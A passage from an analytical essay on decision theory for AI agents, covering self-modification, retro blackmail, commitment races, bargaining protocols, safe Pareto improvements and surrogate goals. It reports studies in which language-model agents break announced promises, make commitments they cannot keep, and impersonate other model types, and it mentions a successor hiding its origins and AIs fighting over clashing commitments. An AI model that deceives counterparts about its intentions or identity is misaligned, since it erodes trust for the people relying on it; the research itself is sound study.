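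Some agents kept more of their promises with experience. In a game where diners split the bill, so each gains by ordering the expensive dish, Claude broke every promise in the first round. After seeing the results, it broke only 6% in the second round and between 12% and 28% in later rounds. GPT-5.2 broke at least 90% in every round. Some broken promises benefited the group. Llama agents usually announced the expensive dish but ordered the cheap one, which left the whole group better off than the GPT-5.2 agents, who ordered the expensive one.

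A model may also promise something it cannot do. *Empty Commitments* (2026) examines this failure in language-model agents, whose abilities depend on how they are deployed. An agent might, for instance, assure a customer that it will check on an order tomorrow even though nothing in its setup will start it again.

Models in mixed groups were the worst at interpreting each other. Some treated an announcement as binding and others did not, and the resulting payoff gaps appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. A hybrid agent that deals with language models should therefore give little weight to what they announce, and expect them to give little weight to its announcements unless it backs them with a deposit, a contract or code that they can check.

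## Predictions made before the agent could commit

A deposit, a contract or a readable program can influence only a counterpart who has not yet decided how to treat the agent. If the counterpart made its forecast last year, nothing the agent signs today will change it. A causal decision theorist counts only the effects of her choices, so she sees no benefit in a commitment aimed at someone who has already forecast what she will do. A hybrid agent that evaluates its commitments causally has the same limit.

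### The copied agent

Soares and Fallenstein show where the limit falls by putting dates on their story of the copied agent. Cooperating together still earns each player 2 and defecting together 1, while a lone defector gets 3 and leaves the cooperator with 0. The agent follows CDT, and events run as follows:

- At time 1, the agent may rewrite itself.
- At time 2, someone copies it.
- At time 3, the agent and its copy may each rewrite themselves.
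- At time 4, they play.

At time 1, the agent turns itself into a cooperator because its copy will inherit the change, so the agent will get 2 instead of 1.

Suppose the agent misses that chance. At time 3, the copy is a separate program that the agent can no longer affect. Let *p* be the chance that the copy cooperates. Cooperating is worth 2*p*, and defecting is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 2*p* + 1. Defecting is better by one point whatever *p* is, so the agent sees no reason to become a cooperator. The copy runs the same code and reaches the same conclusion, so both defect and each gets 1.

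The rewrite at time 1 therefore has to cover time 3 as well. If the agent changed only its move in the game and still used CDT to decide on later edits, it would change the move back at time 3 to get 3 instead of 2. The copy would do the same, and the first rewrite would have achieved nothing.

The agent has the same preferences at both times, but it thinks it can influence fewer things at the later time. Soares and Fallenstein use "optimization target" to mean an agent's preferences together with its method of working out what would happen if it acted differently. Under CDT this target changes over time, and the agent at time 1 would accept some loss to prevent this.

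### Deriving Son-of-CDT

An agent can stop the drift for good by rewriting itself at some time *t* to do, from then on, whatever would have been best according to a causal calculation made at *t*. The result is Son-of-CDT. In Newcomb's problem, for example, the agent chooses at *t* which program to install, and the predictor is right 99% of the time.

If the predictor will read the new program, a one-boxing program earns $979,000 more on average than a two-boxing one. If the predictor read the old program before *t*, the opaque box is already full or empty. If the chance that it is full is *q*, a one-boxing program earns *q* × $1,000,000 on average, and a two-boxing program earns $1,000 more. The agent does best by installing a program that takes one box when the predictor has read the new program and both boxes when the predictor relied on the old one.

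Arbital's *Son of CDT* describes the same split and draws out two odd consequences. First, the successor takes both boxes even if a predictor examined only the parent, correctly worked out what successor the parent would write, and filled the boxes accordingly. Second, any programs the successor later writes keep the parent's date and treat forecasts made before that date as beyond their influence.

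The date is shorthand for whether the rewrite could have causally affected what the forecaster knew. Someone who makes a forecast next year from a snapshot taken before the rewrite counts as an earlier forecaster, and so does someone too far away for news of the rewrite to have reached them.

CDT tells an agent to stop using CDT for future problems but to keep using it for problems already under way. Yudkowsky and Soares think this discredits CDT, because a correct decision theory should recommend its own use. They imagine people hiding decision theory textbooks from loved ones, in case the "correct" theory makes them worse off. Some causal decision theorists, including Simon Burgess and James Joyce, consider the inconsistency rational. DiGiovanni's view that earlier and later selves are separate decision-makers also allows for it. The inconsistency matters to a designer if someone can exploit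 it to make money.

### Retro blackmail

In a variant of the stock-market blackmail that Soares and Fallenstein call retro blackmail, the researcher has the agent's original source code before the agent gets a chance to patch itself so that it will refuse to pay. The researcher knows about this chance and uses the original code to predict whether the agent will take it. The researcher decides whether to release the virus after the agent has had the chance to patch itself. As before, the demand is $100 million and the virus would cost each side $150 million.

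A causal agent sees its options like this, in millions of dollars:

| | Researcher forecasts refusal | Researcher forecasts payment |
|---|---|---|
| Agent applies the patch | 0 | −150 |
| Agent declines the patch | 0 | −100 |

The agent reasons that the researcher is consulting a separate instance of its original code, whose decision it cannot affect. If that instance applies the patch, no virus will come. If it declines the patch, the virus will come, and paying will be cheaper than refusing. The patch never helps and may cost $50 million, so the agent declines it.

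The agent would even pay to avoid the patch. If it puts the chance that the researcher's instance declines the patch at *s*, having the patch costs it an expected $50 million × *s*. Soares and Fallenstein note that *s* can consistently be 1, depending on how the agent models the causal relations, and that the agent would then pay $49 million to keep the patch out. The researcher then releases the virus and collects $100 million, so the agent has lost $149 million. An agent that treated its decision as settling the other instance's decision would apply the patch. The researcher would foresee that and would not release the virus.

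Soares and Fallenstein argue that the causal agent would decline the patch even if it were offered before the researcher obtained the code, because the agent knows that he will obtain the original version. Anyone with that version can therefore place the agent in a problem that began before it could commit.

One possible solution keeps CDT but changes the agent's beliefs about where it is. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) explores the idea that forecasting someone resembles simulating them, so an agent facing a predictor should perhaps think it could be either the prediction or the person. (Anthropics is the study of how to reason about which observer one is.) Suppose the agent thinks it is equally likely to be the instance inside the researcher's forecast or the real agent. If it is in the forecast, applying the patch causes the researcher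 to hold back, which saves the real agent $100 million. If it is the real agent, the patch costs at most $50 million. Applying the patch is then worth at least $25 million on average, and it remains worthwhile as long as the chance of being in the forecast is above one in three.

This works only if the copy of the agent inside the prediction cares about the real agent's money. It is also hard to believe when the researcher has only proved a theorem about the agent's code, since nothing in a proof has a point of view. The paper suggests that the agent should perhaps identify with the prediction even if the predictor doesn't simulate it, but a designer would have to build in that belief deliberately.

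The agent can also avoid retro blackmail if it can show the researcher its patched code before he decides whether to attack. He would normally want to see the current code, because he loses $150 million if he attacks an agent that refuses. The patch would then have a causal effect on his decision, so CDT recommends it. Retro blackmail therefore requires a researcher who cannot check the code again or has chosen not to. He may benefit from not checking, because if he knows that Son-of-CDT gives in to people who relied on the old code, he has a reason to rely only on that code.

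### Whether a causal agent would build such a successor

Contributors to the LessWrong forum have disputed whether a causal agent would write a program that treats forecasts differently depending on when they were made. One imagined an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible and can hand control to a successor at 7 a.m. The agent can choose a successor that reasons like a functional decision theorist about every forecast, or one that does so only for forecasts made after 7 a.m. and reasons causally about the rest. The contributor argued that the agent would choose the first because it would win more in Newcomb-like problems.

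That argument fails if the predictor filled the boxes at 6 a.m., because the choice of successor can't change what is in them. The restricted successor takes both boxes and leaves with $1,000 more than the other successor, whatever the opaque box contains. The contributor eventually agreed. They had assumed that the predictor would make a new forecast once a successor was appointed, in which case both successors would take one box.

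Another contributor pointed out that the successor's design depends on the situations its parent expects it to face. If the parent expected someone to reward programs that choose options alphabetically, it would write such a program. So a causal agent builds the split by date when it expects others to respond only to what its successor does, and when the successor can tell which version they consulted.

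Often the successor can't tell whether the other party relied on its own code or its parent's, so it needs a single response for both cases. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing earns the successor $979,000 more than two-boxing if the predictor read the successor's code, and $1,000 less if it read the parent's. The parent therefore installs one-boxing unless the chance that the predictor read the parent's code is above about 99.9%.

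The choice is closer with blackmail. Suppose the parent assumes that anyone relying on the old code has already predicted payment. A successor that refuses everyone then loses $150 million × *r* on average, while one that pays everyone loses $100 million, so refusing is better if *r* is below two-thirds. The condition is the same as in ordinary blackmail because a causal agent treats those who rely on the old code as attackers whom the commitment will not deter.

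Ignorance can help the agent here. If *r* is one-half, the causal parent installs a refusal that applies to everyone. A blackmailer who forecasts well from the old code will foresee this and hold back too, although the parent didn't count that as a reason for installing the refusal. The agent then does as well against this blackmailer as an updateless agent that treats its choice as settling what its copies do.

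One forum proposal would drop the commitment date. The agent would act as a causal decision theorist would have wished to commit if it could have done so, without any loss, before the universe began. Such an agent refuses the retro blackmailer. But an engineer would have to install this rule, because a causal agent expects only losses from applying it to forecasts already made. For the same reason, an engineer would also have to extend the general commitment to forecasts made before the promise.

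Even this rule may not go far enough. A critic described two distant species that independently build AIs soon after the universe begins. The AIs later meet in a prisoner's dilemma. They may happen to reason alike, but no earlier commitment could have influenced both. The proposer thought they should defect unless they could read each other's code and found it identical. The critic wanted a theory under which they could cooperate without a shared past, but admitted that nobody knew how to work out what one program's choice implies about a similar but different program.

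### Whether an evidential agent escapes

An evidential decision theorist does better in retro blackmail. Before any virus appears, her decision to apply the patch is evidence that the researcher's instance applies it too, since both run the same code on the same question. Applying it is the better choice if she estimates that doing so lowers the chance of an attack by more than a third. If she thinks the two decisions almost certainly match, she puts that chance at nearly 1 without the patch and nearly 0 with it, so she patches and the researcher does not attack.

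She loses this advantage if she learns too much. Suppose she runs a stored copy of her first version on the researcher's problem and sees it decline the patch. Her own choice then gives her no further evidence about what that version does, so she declines too. She therefore has reason to decide before running the copy, like the agent in counterfactual mugging that wants to keep the coin covered.

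Soares and Fallenstein say that EDT is unstable under self-modification for reasons similar to CDT's. *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, by Finnveden, gives an example in which Alice and Bob each choose a program to play a game for them, and each program can pay $1 to send the other player $10. Alice can send a program that always defects or an updateless evidential program, which will cooperate because it expects a similar program on Bob's side to do the same. She thinks there is a 50% chance that Bob will send the updateless program. She also believes that her choice of program tells her nothing about which program Bob will choose or what it will do.

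Alice expects $5 from Bob's side whichever program she sends. The updateless program pays out $1, leaving her $4, while the defector lets her keep all $5, so she sends the defector. If Bob thinks the same way, both get nothing, whereas two updateless programs would have earned them $9 each.

Like the causal agent, Alice has set a cutoff in time, but at a different point. Finnveden concludes that an evidential agent wants its successor to benefit those whose choices were correlated with its own at the handover, and to disregard correlations that the successor acquires later. It would also want the successor to investigate who those parties were. He assumes throughout that neither side can predict or observe the other's choice. If Alice and Bob could see each other's programs, sending an updateless program would be much better.

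A hybrid agent that evaluates commitments evidentially can therefore make commitments that cover some forecasts a causal agent must treat as beyond its influence. These are forecasts based on a model of the agent that would have decided as the agent now does, provided the agent doesn't already know the result. If the virus arrives before an evidential agent has bound itself, the agent pays like any other updateful agent.

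### Forecasts of people and forecasts of software

Schmied thinks that people can ignore the problem because nobody was forecasting their earlier selves precisely enough for it to matter. To exploit the gap, a forecaster would have had to distinguish someone who was going to make the general commitment from someone who was going to adopt functional decision theory. Schmied finds that hard to imagine because the two are so similar.

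Precision matters because the designs differ only when the forecast would have come out differently for a different kind of agent. If a blackmailer threatens everyone because most people pay, a victim would have been threatened even if she were the kind of person who refuses. Functional decision theory then also recommends paying when the demand is less than the damage. Few people have ever been the subject of a forecast precise enough for the designs to differ. An old friend may know that someone is stubborn, but is unlikely to know how she would respond to a blackmailer after reading some decision theory and making a promise to herself.

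Schmied suggests that almost all agents are in the same position when they first see the point of committing. This is much less certain for software, because people can study an earlier version of a program in ways they can't study a person's earlier self. Developers keep earlier versions of their systems, and anyone who has downloaded a model's published weights can keep them indefinitely. Whoever holds an old version can run it thousands of times on the exact situation they have in mind, varying the details, without the current agent finding out.

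A forecast can be out of date even when it comes from a current model. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (2026) describes a test in which one model must pass itself off as another type of model. Before meeting the examiner, it may question a "specimen", a fresh instance of the examiner's type, at any length, and the examiner does not see these conversations. A blackmailer could use a specimen in the same way to learn whether its target's type tends to pay. But the specimen has none of the target's history, so if the target recorded its commitment only in its own notes, or made it in an earlier conversation, the specimen will respond as though no commitment existed.

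Predictions based on an old version of an agent may also be wrong. According to *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, the language model Kimi K2.6 became 3.4 times as likely to call CDT the correct theory after reinforcement learning (training by reward) in such games, measured over 1,000 samples. Before that training, when it favored a theory other than CDT, it often favored a functional or updateless one. What the model says about decision theory may not match how it would act when threatened. Still, anyone who predicted the later model's views from the earlier model's would have been wrong about a question that affects whether blackmail works.

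These errors make stored versions less useful to a blackmailer. With $100 million to gain and $150 million to lose, he should attack only if he thinks payment is at least 60% likely, and the cautious researcher in the original story requires a much higher probability. The more a system changes between versions, the more reason he has to examine the current one, whose commitments can deter him.

Developers can address the rest. Even CDT recommends building agents that refuse, because a developer's choice of code for the first version causes what a later reader finds in it. If that version already refuses, the original source that the researcher steals contains the commitment, which therefore predates the forecast. A hybrid agent should therefore start with its most important commitments in place and use its own judgement to add others.

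Training complicates this because it produces a series of intermediate versions, and the refusal may appear only in the later ones. The developer can restrict access to versions from before it appeared. A contributor to another forum discussion suggested that a successor could hide its origins, or leave others unsure about them, so that nobody could treat it as having come from a causal agent. Such secrecy is hard to reconcile with the hybrid's need to let others inspect its code, and a developer that has already published its old versions cannot use it.

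### What would settle the point

Wolfgang Spohn has argued that people should bind themselves to one-boxing in advance, even if they have no idea whether they will ever face Newcomb's problem. Schwarz uses his Newcomb's Revenge case to object that the benefit depends on which predictors they will meet. The dispute over old predictions similarly depends on how often an agent's counterparts act on a model of the agent that predates its commitments.

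Developers could measure that share. They could record which version of an agent a counterpart tested before dealing with it, and whether the counterpart tested again when offered the current one. They could also put the same threats to old and new versions and count how often the answers match. They would need both measurements, because the old versions would matter only if counterparts use them and their answers predict the current version's.

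The stakes determine how large the share must be to cause trouble. For a causal hybrid that cannot tell who has read what, the limit was two-thirds with the blackmail figures. If the demand were $10 million against the same damage, the limit would fall to one in fifteen. An agent that faces many small demands backed by large threats is therefore most at risk from its own archive.

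## Bargaining with agents that also commit

A blackmailer who reads the agent's code before he strikes will adapt to any refusal he finds there. A rival that has also bound itself may not adapt at all. Game theorists study such conflicts with a game called Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each must either swerve or dare the other to swerve. These payoffs are illustrative:

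| | Other driver swerves | Other driver dares |
|---|---|---|
| Agent swerves | 3 each | agent 1, other 4 |
| Agent dares | agent 4, other 1 | 0 each |

Let *p* be the probability the agent assigns to the other driver swerving. The expected payoff is 4*p* for daring and 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p* for swerving, so the agent expects more from daring if *p* is above one half. Two agents that each put *p* at 0.6 expect 2.4 from daring and 2.2 from swerving, so both dare and get 0.

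DiGiovanni argues that even very capable agents might fight. Some people expect them not to, because fighting leaves everyone worse off, but DiGiovanni replies that this is true only in hindsight. In a game of Chicken that ends in a crash, each driver took a risk that looked worthwhile beforehand.

Talking beforehand may not help. Agreeing that both will swerve is worth 3 to each, so agents who put *p* at 0.6 would sign. But if each puts *p* at 0.8, each expects 3.2 from daring and refuses. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, describe the same obstacle to letting a coin decide who swerves, and add that both drivers have reason to say they expect the other to give way, whatever they believe.

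In a prisoner's dilemma, both sides prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, so programs that cooperate only with each other can achieve it. In Chicken, three outcomes are efficient, meaning that neither side could do better without the other doing worse, and the sides disagree about which to aim for.

### Commitment races

If one driver can show that it has committed to daring before the other decides, the other does best to swerve, and the first driver gets 4. Each driver therefore wants to commit first. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo describes agents that choose purely by expected consequences as both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and give in to credible threats themselves.

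Which agent counts as first depends on how much each has learned about the other's commitments when it makes its own choice, not on clock time. An agent can therefore lose the advantage of going first through reasoning alone, if it concludes that its rival has probably committed already and then yields.

Agents can be under very strong pressure to commit early. Suppose an agent that waits will always meet a rival already committed to daring, so it will swerve and get 1. If it commits now, there is a chance *f* that its rival is also committing, unseen. Committing is worth 4 × (1 − *f*), which is more than 1 as long as *f* is below three-quarters, so the agent should accept nearly a 75% chance of a crash. If both agents estimate *f* at one half, each expects 2 from committing, so both commit and get 0.

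Defensive commitments can also clash. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve to punish bullies but define bullying differently. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other counts any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain.

Suppose two AIs are dividing 100 units of a resource. The first can use all of it, but the second has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution gives them 50 each, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first about 67 and the second about 33. If the first AI asks for 67 and the second for 50, each is following a recognised standard of fairness but sees the other as a bully. In Kokotajlo's story, they meet years after committing and end up in all-out war.

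Kokotajlo expects AI systems to be more prone to this than people are. An AI can make a drastic commitment by altering its code, others may find its threats more credible, and it may have less to fear from retaliation or a bad reputation. When he first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he is now glad that he had no way to bind himself.

### Whether to respond to what the other side does

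One way to avoid a crash in Chicken is to find out whether the other side is daring and swerve if it is. But a rival that learns of this plan will dare, even if it would otherwise have been cautious. This is a simple case of Soto's trade-off between responding well and being exploited.

A simple comparison shows why no single answer suits every agent. In it, some rivals have committed to daring, and the rest adapt to whatever they meet. When two adaptive agents meet, both are assumed to swerve.

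| Agent's policy | Against a rival that adapts | Against a rival bound to dare |
|---|---|---|
| Bound to dare | 4 | 0 |
| Adapts | 3 | 1 |

If *h* is the share of rivals bound to dare, an agent bound to dare gets 4 × (1 − *h*) on average, and one that adapts gets 3 − 2*h*. Binding is better only if *h* is below one half. An agent that wants its commitment to influence its rivals has to decide before it has studied them, so its choice depends on its prior beliefs about *h*.

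Soto argues that learning everything first and then deciding which information to use doesn't solve the agent's problem. If that decision depends on what the agent has learned, the rival can still exploit it, and otherwise the agent is updateless. Even thinking hard about the rival's incentives counts as learning, because it may reveal what the rival is likely to demand.

An updateless agent can end up with a trapped prior, a starting belief that leads it to ignore the evidence that would correct it. Suppose the agent starts out thinking that 80% of rivals will give way. It also thinks that responding to evidence about their demands would invite bullying, so it adopts a policy of always daring. It then discovers that nine in ten rivals are committed to daring. Daring now earns it 0.4 on average, and swerving would earn 1.2. The agent has accurate beliefs about its rivals, but it goes on daring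 because its policy doesn't respond to what it has learned.

### Two updateless agents

DiGiovanni accepts that updatelessness could prevent some foolish commitments, such as a demand made without considering an obvious compromise. But it does not stop two agents from wanting to keep their decisions independent. Each avoids conditioning on the other's demand because doing so would weaken its bargaining position, so they are back in a game of Chicken with simultaneous choices. Each dares if its starting beliefs make the other seem likely enough to swerve, and they may start with different beliefs. Demski has described such a pair as racing to make the least informed decision.

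Philosophers noticed a related problem before anyone proposed updateless decision theory. Game theorists commonly assume that a rational player's opponent will foresee her choice. Edward McClennen argued that this assumption would justify an absurd rule, under which a player judges each strategy as though her opponent would see it and then respond. In Chicken, she would expect her opponent to swerve if she dares, giving her a payoff of 4, and to dare if she swerves, giving her 1. She would therefore dare, and two players who both follow the rule would crash.

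In *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*, Gibbard (1992) agreed that the rule is absurd but denied that the assumption leads to it. A player may reasonably think, "If I am going to dare, he expects me to," but it doesn't follow that he would have expected it if she were to dare. Gibbard compares her to someone who is owed prizes of $58 and $67 and will be paid only if he states the correct total. He is good at arithmetic, so he can be confident that whatever total he arrives at will be right, but he would be foolish to choose $130 over $125 because $130 is more money.

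Gibbard's distinction matters for AI agents because the second thought is sometimes true as well. If a rival will read the agent's program and respond to it, a different program really would bring a different response. An agent goes wrong when it reasons this way about a rival that has already committed or will never read its program.

### How the three designs fare

A hybrid agent can study how its rivals behave before deciding what to demand, and commit only against the rivals it understands. Suppose it thinks the share of rivals committed to daring is equally likely to be 20% or 80%. If it must choose without knowing the share, committing and adapting both have an average payoff of 2.0. If it can learn the share first, it commits when the share is 20% and adapts when it is 80%, which raises its average payoff to 2.3.

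But rivals can use the delay to bind themselves. If one does, the hybrid updates, swerves and gets 1. With these figures, waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of a rival committing first is below about 23%. Waiting may raise that chance, because a rival that knows the hybrid hasn't committed yet has a reason to commit first.

An updateless agent whose policy is to stand firm doesn't yield to a rival just because the rival committed first. It can also learn what share of rivals have committed and respond to that, provided its starting beliefs treat this evidence as safe to use. If they don't, it has a trapped prior and won't respond to the evidence.

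The general commitment gives little guidance in Chicken. Committing to dare would have been good if the rival was going to adapt, but terrible if the rival had already committed to daring. Two agents that have both made the general commitment can each conclude that they should have committed to daring first, so both dare and they crash.

### Whether capable agents would avoid the race

Yudkowsky thinks that only agents who would act foolishly against a committed opponent get into commitment races. His example is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide $10 and both get nothing if the other refuses. If someone demands $6, Yudkowsky accepts with a probability slightly below five-sixths. The demander then expects slightly less than $5, so committing to the aggressive demand gains nothing, however early it happens. He developed his decision theory because he doubted that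 two perfectly rational agents who understood each other would be unable to avoid mutual defection, and he recommends the same suspicion about commitment races.

Soto replies that he has seen no convincing argument that most superintelligences would share the beliefs or the standards of fairness this requires. He also thinks that greater intelligence helps less here than with other problems. Beating a human at Go gets easier as a system improves, but beating a copy of itself does not. More intelligent agents will find better ways to cooperate, but also better ways to trick each other into giving up a little more.

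Dai, who has thought about the problem since 2009, doesn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's reasoning about one game into a general theory. Yudkowsky has said he doesn't know how to resolve the underlying difficulty either, and was describing what a solution should look like. Kokotajlo is fairly optimistic because, if many agents resist bullying even when doing so hurts them, aggressive commitments will lead to a lot of fights and agents will have less reason to make them.

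*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025; "ASI" means artificial superintelligence) argues that an agent can think for as long as it likes, provided it commits before it examines its rival's commitment. In the essay's proposal, each side demands a share of a pie without looking at the other's demand, and mildly punishes the other for taking too much. It destroys whatever the other takes beyond what its own demand left over, plus half a point for every point by which it falls short of its own demand.

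If both agents demand 51%, each gets 47%. If the same rule extends to other shared demands, agents who both demand *d*% get (200 − 3*d*)% each. They get 20% each if both demand 60%, and nothing if both demand two-thirds. The scheme therefore works if the agents already roughly agree about what to ask for.

The essay's author later found a possibly fatal flaw. An agent can do better by adding an exception under which it gives way to a rival that bound itself to an ultimatum without knowing about the exception. If agents adopt this exception, committing blindly to an ultimatum becomes advantageous again, even though the exception seems harmless because it cannot have encouraged a rival that didn't know about it.

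### Refusing unfair demands in proportion

In general, Yudkowsky's remedy is to make a fair demand and refuse unfair ones just often enough that a rival gains nothing by making them. In Chicken, the fair result gives each player 3. If the rival is committed to daring, the agent should therefore swerve slightly less than three-quarters of the time. The rival's expected payoff is then slightly under 3, and the agent's is about 0.75, compared with 1 if it always swerved.

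The policy also limits the damage when two agents honestly disagree about what is fair. Suppose the AI in the resource example asks for 67 of the 100 units, and the other agent, which thinks 50 is fair, accepts 75% of the time. On average, the first gets about 50 units and the second about 25. They waste a quarter of the resource, which is much better than a war.

DiGiovanni argues that this policy removes the danger only if almost everyone adopts it, or if rivals choose their own policies in response to it. He doubts that either condition will hold. Two agents that share a decision theory may still model the problem differently or rely on different evidence about each other. They may also have learned to bargain among different populations, so each may have good reason to think its own method is best. The agent that follows the fair policy doesn't choose it in response to its rival's policy,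 because that would let the rival exploit it, and the rival may refuse to respond for the same reason.

The fair policy can fail to deter daring if some other agents always give way. Suppose one agent in ten always gives way, and a driver can't tell these agents from those that follow the fair policy. Daring is then worth about 3.1, which is better than swerving. The other agents can deter daring again by swerving less than 72% of the time. If half the population always gives way, the others must swerve less than half the time. If three-quarters always give way, the others can't deter daring even by never swerving. An agent avoids this problem if other drivers can recognise it as a refuser.

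Yudkowsky has also suggested that two sides with different ideas of fairness should make concessions in steps. Each first offers the deal it considers fair, then a series of deals that are worse for itself and slightly worse for the other side, until the two series meet. This reduces conflict, and neither side gains by starting from a more selfish idea of fairness.

DiGiovanni objects that one side may not want to take part in the procedure. He imagines an aligned AI called Friendly and a misaligned one called Clippy. Clippy is confident that Friendly will back down, and it doesn't much mind a fight. If Clippy agrees to the procedure, Friendly will know that disagreement has become less dangerous and may demand more, so Clippy declines. Friendly could promise not to raise its demand, but that promise is hard to verify even when Clippy can read Friendly's code.

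DiGiovanni expects aggressive demands to be unusual, because more agents will accept a fair offer than an unfair one, but he doubts this is enough to rule out agents with strange values that care little about losses from conflict.

### A delay before commitments bind

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, gives an example in which two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of something. Verifying what the other has done takes time, so both may lock in the demand before either finds out. Each could instead promise to drop its demand if it clashes with the other's, but may fear that a rival who knew this would ask for more.

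The boomerang protocol uses a delay to undo such clashes. The parties register their commitments with a shared authority, such as a blockchain or an international body, which records when each one arrived. A commitment becomes binding only after a fixed period. During that period, each party submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw its commitment. Only the party that registered later may make its decision depend on the other's.

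Suppose Alice registers a commitment to dare. A second later, Bob registers one too, before he has seen hers. The delay gives him time to notice the clash, and he can decide to withdraw if Alice doesn't. Alice expects this and keeps her commitment, so she gets 4 and he gets 1 instead of both getting 0. A further rule lets Bob offer Alice something better if she withdraws. If the drivers can pay each other, he might propose that they both swerve and that he pay her 1.5, which would leave her with 4.5 and him with 1.5.

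Without sealing, the delay would start a new race to reveal a final decision early. The protocol discourages early disclosure by letting anyone who learns a sealed decision before the deadline cancel the commitment. A trusted go-between could get around this rule by submitting a decision for Alice and vouching for it without revealing the sealed version.

The protocol also rewards whoever registers first, so the race remains, but losing it is less disastrous. Bob might still dare, hoping to gain a reputation for ruthlessness. The most serious weakness is that the parties can commit elsewhere. An agent that has already written a demand into its own code has nothing to register, and a party that is good at committing quickly has strong reason to oppose the system. The delay suits hybrid agents, which would use it to learn about the clash and respond.

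### Safe Pareto improvements

The remedies so far require the parties to agree about fairness or about who came first. A safe Pareto improvement does not require that agreement. It changes how the parties bargain in a way that leaves none of them worse off, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced the idea for people who send representatives to play on their behalf. These people can agree to change which options their representatives consider and how the representatives value the results.

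*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) applies it to programs that read each other's code. In the paper's example, two AI assistants arrange a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first assistant's user and 1 to the second's, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first user and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each user. If the assistants fail to agree, both users get nothing.

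Each assistant thinks the other will probably submit a program that demands its own favourite slot but concedes to a program that never concedes. The best reply is a program that never concedes, so both submit one and the meeting doesn't happen, even though either could have submitted a conditional program.

The proposed solution is a renegotiation program. It works out what would happen if both sides followed their original programs. If the result is wasteful and the other side's program proposes the same improvement, the renegotiation program carries out that improvement. Otherwise it follows the original program. Here, both could propose slot 3 whenever they would otherwise fail to agree, so each would get 1.

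DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, each player will always be willing to renegotiate at least up to the point where each gets the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient outcome. In both the meeting example and Chicken, that payoff is 1 each. An important assumption is that nobody punishes a program merely for being willing to renegotiate.

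In Chicken, a fallback like this can tempt players to dare. An agent with *p* at 0.4 would ordinarily swerve, because swerving is worth 1.8 and daring 1.6. If it expects the other side to accept a fallback worth 1 each in place of a crash, it dares, because daring is now worth 2.2. Its rival would have been better off never offering to renegotiate.

The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore considers it essential that taking part doesn't raise anyone's demands. One test is whether an agent demands the same as it would if its counterpart had refused to take part. A stricter test compares the agent's demand with what it would have demanded if it had known beforehand that its counterpart would refuse. An agent that asks for 60% whether or not the other side takes part passes the first test, but it fails the second if it would have asked for only 50% knowing beforehand that the other side would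 refuse. The group hasn't settled whether agents need to pass the stricter test.

Another approach improves every outcome in the same proportion, so nobody has a new reason to be aggressive. Sauerberg and Oesterheld start with a harsher version of Chicken, in which one player has an extra option that it would never choose. The players agree to write down "dare" or "swerve" as mere tokens, and bind themselves to actions and payments that depend on the tokens.

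| Tokens | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. In both games, a player does better by daring only if it thinks the other is more than five-sixths likely to swerve. The players can therefore keep disagreeing about who will swerve, and neither does worse than before, whatever happens.

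The extra option makes this possible because it yields a total of 8, which the players can share through payments, whereas the ordinary outcomes total at most 6. The milder Chicken at the start of this section has no such surplus. Both players swerving already gives the largest possible total, so any improvement must leave each player's payoff there at 3. But a rescaling that keeps 3 fixed and changes anything else lowers either the 4 or the 0.

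Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that an outsider can often help in such games. The players sell the outsider a contract whose value depends on how the tokens fall, like insurance. This makes improvements possible in nearly every game where the total payoff can vary. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested their methods on randomly generated games and found improvements much more often than earlier methods did, especially when players could pay each other. Those results assume that the players can bind themselves jointly before they play, which agents in a commitment race may not have time to do.

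### Surrogate goals and the order of commitments

A surrogate goal is a safe Pareto improvement designed for threats. An agent gives itself, or its successor, a goal it didn't previously care about, such as preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere of one exact diameter. The hope is that people who want to threaten the agent will threaten to make the sphere, so that carrying out a failed threat does no real harm. Tobias Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* calls this goal a "honeypot". According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann named it in a blog post the following year.

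For an agent that has bound itself to refuse blackmail, this would reduce what it still loses by refusing. In the stock-market example, the bound agent still expected to lose $1.5 million a year to attackers that its refusal didn't deter. If those attackers threatened the surrogate instead of releasing a virus, the agent would lose almost nothing.

The threatener must find the new threat at least as attractive as the old one. If the two threats are about equally hard for the threatener to carry out, the agent must therefore be equally likely to give in to either. If it gave in more readily to threats against the surrogate, it would invite more of them. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann notes that the parties usually don't know exactly how attractive the two threats are. A threatener who doubts that the agent cares about platinum spheres will go back to the virus.

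The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that a surrogate goal may work only if the agent adopts it before making any other bargaining commitments. An agent that already cares about the surrogate when it sets its demands has something to lose from threats, so it has a reason not to ask for too much. If it sets its demands first, expecting any threats to be redirected at a surrogate later, it can ask for too much at little risk. Its counterparts may foresee this and refuse to redirect their threats.

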